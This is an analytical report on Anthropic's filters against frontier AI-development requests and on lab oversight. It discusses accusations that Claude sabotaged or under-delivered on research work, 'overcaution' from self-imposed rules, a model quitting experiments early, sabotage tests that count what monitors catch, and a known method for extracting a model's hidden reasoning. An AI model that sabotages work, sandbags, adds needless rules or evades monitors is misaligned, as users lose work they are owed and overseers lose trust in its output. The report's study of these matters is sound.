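Arbus denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage work and blamed "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it made for itself during a long task. Arbus advised users to have Claude review those rules and remove them. Anthropic had seen the same behaviour in its own work and in models without the new training limits, according to Huxiu's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. The explanation fits Keeper's case fairly well, because a model might easily make itself a rule against sorting people by skin colour.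 It fits Astropulse's case less well, because an audit there found needlessly repeated calculations and a broken text-handling instruction, which look more like ordinary bugs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude als Saboteur?*, points out that the reply came from an employee's account and that the company had made no formal statement.

Xinya Du, a professor at the University of Texas at Dallas, tested the accusation by telling Claude Code that its code would train a new model and that no person would review it. At first, this seemed to make Claude take 42 percent longer and produce 25 percent fewer kernels that beat PyTorch, a standard software library. Critics noticed that Du had overlooked a time limit of 1,200 seconds. A model that works longer is more likely to run out of time, which can look like worse code. When Du extended the test to 36 tasks, the gap in quality shrank to 7 percent and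 was no longer statistically significant. Claude also wrote about a quarter more code, which is evidence against reduced effort. A test of this size could still miss a small effect.

Several accusers cited Claude's own admissions. These are very weak evidence, as the software founder Drew Breunig argued, because a model will nearly always apologise when an angry user presses it, even for a good decision. An audit by a second model is better evidence when it points to a line of code people can run, as Keeper's did. But it is poor evidence of motive, because almost any large project contains mistakes that a hostile reviewer could call deliberate.

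Some bad results also occur because the model gives up early. Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, reports that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63 percent of the research tests described in its system card. A user who expected a finished experiment may be unable to tell giving up early from sabotage.

The evidence so far supports claims of bad and sometimes unreported code changes, but not of a deliberate scheme. Many people suspected one partly because Anthropic had run a hidden filter for two days in June. Screenshots of the old system card circulated again in November as if they described the current model. Interconnects had warned in June that one misplaced element could damage trust in an otherwise careful safety policy. The training limit in Fable 5.2 may prolong the suspicion. Anthropic disclosed the limit and applies it equally to all users,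 but the affected answers carry no notice, so a developer with a slow kernel can't tell whether the cause is the limit, an ordinary mistake or a hard problem.

### Safety research

External safety researchers need much of the help the filter blocks. Testing whether different pretraining data makes a model more honest requires running a pretraining pipeline. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, need software to run large models.

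A filter can deter legitimate developers without flagging any of their requests. By the day after Fable 5's release, one safety researcher had asked many friends in the field whether the hidden filter would affect their projects. Almost none could tell, so they were very hesitant to use the model at all. A false-positive rate would not include the work they took elsewhere. The visible filter removed most of this uncertainty, because they could now try a request and see whether it was flagged.

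The remaining loss is probably modest for projects that use small models on a few chips, and larger for those that train models closer to the frontier. Anthropic's own safety researchers are exempt from the customer filter, which reduces the loss for the field as a whole. But the exemption also shifts the best-equipped safety research into the company whose models most need outside scrutiny.

Researchers could measure this cost by running a set of safety tasks with the filter on and off, which would show how many tasks it interrupts and how much worse the results become. The tasks could resemble those in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, in which Kirk, Souly and colleagues had four Claude models act as research agents at a frontier company and checked whether they refused or undermined safety work. All four models were older than Fable 5, so the study tested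 the models' own behaviour and not a filter around them.

### An advantage for the company that sets the filter

Whatever Anthropic's motives, its researchers can use its best model for work that the filter stops others from doing with it. If a start-up's training code ends up 5 percent less efficient with the fallback than it would have been with Fable 5, the start-up wastes about $100,000 of the $2 million a month it pays for a thousand H100s. A large rival with ten thousand chips wastes more, but it can have its own kernel specialists improve the code. The filter therefore probably hurts new companies with few experts the most, relative to their size.

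The companies that could gain the most from help with AI self-improvement should get the closest scrutiny. But careful and careless start-ups send much the same requests, so a filter by topic cannot slow the careless ones without slowing the careful ones too. A more accurate classifier would not remove that delay for careful start-ups.

Competition limits the advantage for now, because a company can lose customers if its filter is too broad. Schirano built a tool called DoNotSabotage that automatically sends research work to OpenAI's or Google's models instead of Claude, and Astropulse threatened to stop using Anthropic's models until the problem was "provably resolved". This pressure would disappear if the leading AI companies all adopted the same filter, though that is also when the filter would do the most for safety. Someone outside those companies would therefore need to check what a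 shared filter blocks and what it allows.

### Whether a filtered model is still better than none

Anthropic admitted in its launch announcement for Fable 5 that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal". It later replied to complaints about the biology filter that waiting for a more precise classifier would have been worse, because it would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. A biologist whose question went to an Opus model was no worse off than before the launch, while an accountant had a better model in the meantime.

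This argument strongly supports a visible fallback on a new model. It is weaker for an agent that stops halfway, because a developer who had stayed with the older model would have the finished work. It fails for the hidden filter, because a person who trusts a weakened answer may end up worse off than one who never asked.

Competition also complicates the comparison. If two start-ups are competing to train similar models and the filter happens to flag only one of them, that company may be worse off than if neither had access, even though its own tools are no worse than before.

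The reply also justifies a broad filter only until a narrower one is ready. In biology, Anthropic narrowed its filter within two months and published the size of the change. It has published no comparable figure for frontier model development. A user who accepts a broad filter at launch can reasonably ask for such a figure later, and ask which harmless requests the company still blocks on purpose.

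### Open-weight models

Developers can run open-weight models without a filter. The best of these are some months behind the best closed models, so a filter on closed models only delays access to a given level of help.

Suppose a company's research would take a year with the fallback, and Fable 5 would let it work 10 percent faster. With Fable 5, it would finish in 10.9 months. If it uses the fallback for six months and then switches to a new open model as good as Fable 5, it would finish in about 11.5 months (6 + 6/1.1). In this invented example, the filter delays the company by about 17 days, half the 33 days it would lose if no open model ever caught up.

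The real effect could last longer, because closed models keep improving. By the time an open model matches Fable 5, Anthropic may be filtering a better one, so the company relying on open models always stays some months behind. The delay would disappear only if newer models stopped adding much to this kind of work, or if open models caught up completely.

Open models also make the filter easier for its targets to avoid. An organisation with thousands of chips can easily run the largest open model on its own machines, where no outside company can see what it asks or close its account. It can also fine-tune that model on its own training code, which might close some of the gap with closed models. Harmless developers can switch too, usually by renting access from a hosting company, but they have to rebuild their agents around a different model.

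Some experts still expected the filter to matter. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the South China Morning Post that Chinese developers might find it "nearly impossible now" to speed up their own model development with Anthropic's latest model. His claim covers only that model, and those developers have others, including open models built in China.

How far open models lag behind closed ones also depends partly on other safeguards. Training on a closed model's outputs can help open models catch up, and Anthropic says people often do this on an industrial scale through thousands of fake accounts. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing Claude's earlier messages while keeping the record of its thinking, a publicly known way to extract that thinking. If such measures slow open models down, the filter on frontier model development will withhold help for longer.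 Anthropic also expects the API change to affect the custom software of a small number of customers.

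## Deciding borderline requests and choosing a response

Open models and rival assistants can answer most questions about agents, so a restriction is worthwhile only for the few requests where a good answer would matter and is hard to get elsewhere. Five questions help identify those requests. They are this report's own synthesis of the evidence on scaffolds, training code and filters, not any developer's policy.

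1. What does the answer add to what the person can get elsewhere, such as from published code or an open model? The natural unit is time saved, which could be an evening or several months.
2. Does the gain stay in one product, or does it improve models in general?
3. How much compute stands behind the request?
4. Does the system change and select its own successors without human review?
5. Who is asking, and with what safeguards?

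An answer can dangerously speed up another developer only if it saves a lot of time, improves models in general, and reaches someone with many chips. If a request clearly lacks any one of these, a judge can usually stop there and help. Human review matters because help can have a larger effect than it seemed if it goes into a loop that picks its own successors. The requester's identity is checked last because checking it takes the most paperwork and intrudes most on privacy, and few requests get that far.

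### Seven requests

| Request | Verdict | Deciding question |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for a customer-support agent | Full help | Does the gain stay in one product? |
| Two hundred agents migrating a bank's code | Full help | What does the answer add? |
| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on one machine | Full help | How much compute is there? |
| A GPU kernel for a public library | Full help | What does the answer add? |
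| An interpretability tool | Full help | Does it improve models in general? |
| An agent that rewrites its own scaffold against a research benchmark | Help with logging, and a person approves each version | Does it select successors without review? |
| A pretraining pipeline for thousands of chips at an unknown company | Fallback until the company passes a check | Who is asking, and with what safeguards? |

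A support agent has to remember that a customer reported a broken kettle earlier in the week. Saving that note improves one shop's service but doesn't improve the underlying model. The same code could store an AI research agent's failed experiments, but a developer can write a basic version in an evening, so withholding it wouldn't delay anyone's research. A good answer might also suggest when to delete the notes, since they will include customers' addresses and complaints.

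The code that agents work on is a better clue to a request's danger than the number of agents. Suppose a bank wants two hundred agents to move two million lines of payment code to a newer programming language. One agent divides up the code, the others translate it, and tests compare the new program's output with the old one's. The bank could use the same orchestration for AI research, but most such designs are public, so the number of agents is little reason for concern. If the agents were instead moving an AI laboratory's training code from Nvidia chips to a rarer kind, few engineers could do the job, and the request should be treated like one for help with a pretraining pipeline.

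Fine-tuning all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 128 gigabytes, which fits on one machine with eight H100s. A week on that machine uses 1,344 chip-hours and costs about $4,000. Ten thousand chips running for ninety days use 21.6 million chip-hours, about 16,000 times as many. Somebody could use the same machine to remove the refusals from an open model, but that falls under rules against specific misuse.

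The kernel runs on GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, and everyone who downloads the library will benefit, including laboratories with large clusters. Suppose the kernel takes up 5 percent of training time and the new version runs 1.2 times as fast. A ninety-day training run then finishes about 18 hours sooner (90 × 0.05 × (1 − 1/1.2) = 0.75 days), which is far below a threshold of months. If the kernel took up 40 percent of the time and ran twice as fast, the run would finish 18 days sooner, and a judge using a threshold of weeks might hesitate. Speedups that large are rare in code that experts have already tuned.

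An interpretability tool doesn't by itself make a model more capable, but the code around it can make a request hard to judge. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, an online post about Anthropic's June filter, calls the border between frontier model development and other AI research, including much safety research, "extremely blurry". For example, a tool for studying a very large open model has to split the model across many chips, and the code for that looks a lot like training infrastructure. One quick check is whether the code updates the model's weights. Most interpretability tools only read them, though other safety projects have to train models.

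The self-rewriting agent is harder to judge because its score measures how well it proposes and runs machine learning experiments, so a better version is a better researcher. The Darwin Gödel Machine went through 80 rounds in about two weeks, or roughly six new versions a day, which a person could review. A model can therefore help while building in an approval step, a spending limit and a final test on tasks the agent never saw during the search. The customer can delete the approval step later, but logging partly makes up for this. The agent has to call a model in every round, so the company that runs the model would see if the project moved from prompts and tools to training scripts.

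The pretraining pipeline can't be approved early, because it would produce a general model, the company has thousands of chips, and public code leaves out many of the details that matter at that scale. The decision therefore depends on the company's identity and safeguards. At the rental prices used earlier, 4,000 H100s cost about $8 million a month, and a company spending that much can normally show who runs it and how it will test the finished model. If it can't or won't, that is a reason for caution.

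### Where two careful judges could differ

Two judges who agree on every fact about the kernel could still reach different verdicts if one adds up the time saved at every laboratory that uses the library and the other counts only the largest gain to any one developer. If ten laboratories each finish 18 hours sooner, the first judge counts more than a week saved. Counting the largest gain fits the danger better, because ten small savings at ten companies don't bring any dangerous model a week closer. But the total would matter if the same library received a new kernel every week.

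They could also disagree about the self-rewriting agent. One judge might help in full, without logging, because the code for two such systems is public. A more cautious judge might reply that those systems got better at fixing bugs, whereas this one would get better at research, and that nobody knows how far such gains go. A small experiment could narrow this disagreement. The cautious judge would have less reason to worry if the evolved scaffold gained little on unseen research tasks, or lost its advantage when the developer switched models.

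Judges would disagree most about the unknown company, because they have the least evidence about it. A judge who believes that nearly all such companies are careful will see a start-up delayed for weeks by undeserved suspicion, while one who thinks new companies' safeguards usually lag behind their models will see exactly the kind of case the line is meant for. Neither belief has good data behind it, so more argument is unlikely to help. It would be better to look for facts about the company, such as a published safety policy or an agreement with outside testers.

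### Comparing the responses

| Response | What a careless developer loses | What a careful developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full help | Nothing | Nothing |
| Help with logging | Possibly its account, if a pattern emerges | Some privacy |
| Fallback | The difference between two models | The same, plus the interruption |
| Vetted access | The best help, unless it deceives the reviewers | Time, paperwork and privacy |
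| Refusal | All help from this model | The same |

Suppose the unknown company would need eight months to build its pipeline from public code, six with help from the fallback model, and five with help from the best model. Full help saves it three months, and the fallback saves it two. Refusal saves it no time only if no other assistant would help. If a rival's model could also get the job done in six months, refusing would slow the company no more than offering the fallback would, and the developer could no longer observe the project.

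Under these invented figures, the fallback would save the company two months, which a judge who thinks the company is dangerous should not accept. The fallback is better suited to a judge who doesn't know whether the company is dangerous, because it limits the harm of either mistake.

Logging works better for AI development than for biology, where finding a dangerous answer in the logs the next day could be too late. Building a frontier model takes months and thousands of questions, so a reviewer who notices a dangerous pattern in the logs in the third week can still withhold most of the help.

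Outright refusal makes the most sense when the request itself reveals a harmful purpose. For example, if an employee asks how to hide a large training run from the laboratory that owns the chips, even a weaker model should not answer.

### Vetted access in cybersecurity and biology

Vetting lets a company give its best help to people it has reason to trust. The most developed programmes are in cybersecurity, where the same knowledge serves attackers and defenders. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how answers change with the user's level of access. In its example, a user asks for a working demonstration of a published software flaw. Standard GPT-5.5 refuses or offers a safer alternative, such as a scanner that checks for affected versions. For a vetted defender, the same model writes the demonstration and a vulnerable server to test it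 on, but declines a request to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for a smaller group under stronger checks, builds the requested tool.

OpenAI has since reorganised this access under the name Daybreak. Its Blue tier covers defensive work such as analysing malware. Its Red tier, generally open only to organisations, covers authorised attacks on a customer's own systems. After approval, an administrator still has to enable the access for particular staff or projects, and in OpenAI's coding tool the user also has to switch it on. Customers may not resell the access or build it into products for others. For the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, only the Red tier reduces refusals.

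Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. An organisation applies once, identifying itself, describing its security work and attesting to its own security controls. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. It considers what the organisation mainly does, whom it serves, and whether someone could divert the access or a government could compel it. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic and the US government together review every new organisation in depth for the highest tier. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

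Vetted access is further behind in biology. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it said it was rolling out a programme to give vetted researchers access to Mythos 5's biology skills. Professional biologists spent the summer using the fallback. In its announcement of Fable 5.1, Anthropic said it had set up an access programme with the US government and expected to open enrolment for scientists soon.

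Neither company's help pages describe such a programme for AI research. Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 and 5.1 mentions plans to open up access for cyber defence and biology research, but offers customers in the frontier development category only a feedback button. The same page lists that category among those with the lowest false-positive rates as of September, though it gives no figures. If that is right, most customers Anthropic flags in this category are working on the filtered topic, and vetting could give the careful companies among them the better model.

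Vetting an AI developer is harder than vetting a security team, which can show that it owns the server it wants to test. The developer would have to show that a model it hasn't built yet will have adequate safeguards, and reviewers can only go by evidence such as the developer's safety policy, its protection against theft and its record with earlier models. The framework that California's SB 53 requires would give reviewers a starting point, but a young company may be too small for the law to cover.

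The reviewer's interests are also a problem. If Anthropic ran the programme, its rivals would have to show their plans to a competitor that gains by rejecting them. An independent body or a government agency would be a better judge, and its approval could count at every AI company, so a start-up would need to apply only once. Until such a body exists, a company could at least publish its criteria, give reasons for rejections and let an outsider hear appeals.

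### Judging accounts by their patterns and compute

An account's history often shows more than any single request. Training code for a large model usually specifies how the work is divided among chips, so a reviewer can calculate how many chips the run is configured to use. If eight chips share each layer of the model, eight such groups hold successive layers, and sixty-four copies of this setup process different text, the total is 4,096 chips (8 × 8 × 64). But a student could have copied that file from a tutorial. A month of crash reports from 4,096 chips, with several reports a day, is much better evidence of a real cluster.

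Other patterns suggest the same thing, such as weeks of questions about one unfinished model, or many accounts that send parts of the same code. Patterns can also reveal a harmless explanation. The protein team's requests, for example, would keep mentioning amino acids, and after one check a reviewer could exempt the whole account instead of interrupting it every day.

A capable organisation can hide much of this by removing chip counts from its files and describing crashes in general terms. Leaving out those details gets it less specific help, so even imperfect monitoring has some effect. The company that rents out the chips has better information about compute than the company that runs the model, but combining their records would give both companies a detailed picture of a customer's business.

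Monitoring one company's requests already intrudes heavily on privacy. Anthropic requires members of its cybersecurity programme to let it keep their data, with exceptions for some customers, and by default it has people review automated safety flags. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that Anthropic asks for a government identity document and a live selfie to unlock certain features. An agent's records can also include other people's information. A reviewer who opened the accounting company's overnight log to find out why the agent had started so many processes might see clients' tax returns.

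For AI start-ups, the loss of privacy is also a commercial risk, because their training code may be their most valuable secret and the company reading it may be a competitor. Anthropic is introducing a system that keeps the retained data in cloud storage under the customer's control. AI companies could also keep only flagged requests, delete them after a fixed period, and bar reviewers from sharing what they read with the company's own researchers. An ordinary developer should lose no privacy over a progress file, but close monitoring is easier to justify for customers who repeatedly ask for help with very large training runs.

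### A laboratory's own use

None of these responses affects a laboratory that uses its own model. The safeguards there have to apply to how the laboratory works.

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) proposed four such safeguards in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, after a two-day workshop with twenty participants from universities, companies, civil society and policymaking. They said developers should have the first two in place by the time AI agents automate most of their research and engineering.

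- The developer's staff thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained, tested and shown to be safe. They inspect training data and experimental code for signs of sabotage, and they don't rely on an AI system to judge safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it.
- The developer has tools to catch internal agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run, and a plan for restricting or shutting them down. The tools have to work even against agents that try to evade them.
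- The developer quickly tells its home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that arises from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models it uses only internally.
- The developer's security can stop outsiders, employees and AI systems from stealing its critical software.

The last two are due by the time AI agents can improve rapidly to catastrophic capabilities with little human help. Clymer and colleagues give the example of agents reaching that level within a year, with help from at most a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. They say this may never happen.

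Under their test, the earlier deadline arrives when a laboratory would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. We can apply this test roughly using estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers. Kwa estimated that AI made Anthropic's researchers 2.5 times as fast in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, giving up AI would cut their output by 60 percent (1 − 1/2.5), compared with about 50 percent for laying off half the staff, so Anthropic would be past the deadline. Redwood's April estimate of 1.55 implies a loss of only 35 percent, which would leave Anthropic well short of it. The higher speed-ups that follow from METR's assessment would put Anthropic clearly past it by October.

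Clymer and colleagues meant their thresholds to aid discussion, not to serve as triggers, and they warned that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. A laboratory that began when the paper appeared might still be unprepared. Anthropic has said that human code review has become a bottleneck, which suggests that the requirement for staff to understand the work is already getting harder to meet.

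An outsider can't tell from a promise whether a laboratory is meeting these goals. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics that would help.

| How to collect them | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; its scores compared with those of people and mixed teams; how often oversight catches deliberate sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; gains in computing efficiency |
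| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Day-to-day records | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work; attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Company data | Number and performance of researchers; how the company divides its computing power; computing's share of research spending; what AI may do without approval |

The sabotage experiment is one of the most informative tests of a laboratory's oversight. Researchers give a model access to a copy of the laboratory's systems and instruct it to ruin experiments or plant hidden weaknesses, then count how many attempts the monitors catch. If the monitors catch 70 out of 100, the laboratory knows its oversight would miss many attempts by a model of similar skill. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would attempt sabotage without being told to, so the laboratory also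 needs a record of real incidents.

Chan and colleagues stress that the metrics work best together. If AI plays a larger part in major decisions while defects in its work are rising, people may be losing control of the process. Either change alone would be less worrying. To track oversight, they suggest companies begin with surveys on high-stakes decisions, records of researchers' time, and lists of what AI may do without approval, because these are the easiest to collect.

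Some of the numbers are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues want governments to set up confidential reporting. Companies could report how they divide their computing power, for example. That would partly replace the check that Anthropic dropped from METR's assessment.

### A waiting period before new models do research

In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also announced an experimental waiting period for the company's own use of new models. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the promise and finds it inadequate almost beyond words. Häggström calculates that if humans lose control of AI after six more generations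 of models, the waits will add up to at most 84 days.

The real delay would probably be shorter still, because Anthropic's researchers would keep working with the previous model during the two-week wait. If the new model would have made them 10 percent faster, they lose about 1.3 days of progress (14 − 14/1.1). If it would have doubled their speed, they lose seven days. The wait therefore delays research most when the new model is a large improvement, which is also when a laboratory most needs time to test it.

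Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic has not adopted that voluntarily. Lifland (2026) modelled both versions in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
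| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from wide ranges. The figures for the 14-day wait assume that it stays in force throughout the period of rapid acceleration. Those for the longer wait assume, generously, that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Lifland welcomes the 14-day wait partly as practice for something stronger, and recommends waiting more than 90 days. If the 14-day wait is a trial, Lifland's judgement seems fairer than Häggström's, but on these figures it is far too short to be the main safeguard.

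Someone also has to check that the promise is kept. A researcher who uses the new model to debug a training script on the tenth day may have broken the promise, and outsiders would never know. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for embedded evaluators, independent inspectors with roughly an employee's access to a laboratory. Anthropic has begun working with some. Embedded evaluators could check which model did which work and collect several of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose.

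OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limiting the models themselves. Laboratories would agree on a series of shared limits, based partly on how well a model predicts text after pretraining, and would cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's figures on this measure and offering to collaborate. One of Kaplan's reservations is that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, so a laboratory could stay under a limit and still make the finished model much more capable.

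A laboratory that waits or accepts a limit alone may fall behind one that doesn't, possibly in another country. IFP, a policy institute in Washington, recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to develop joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify that both sides follow them.
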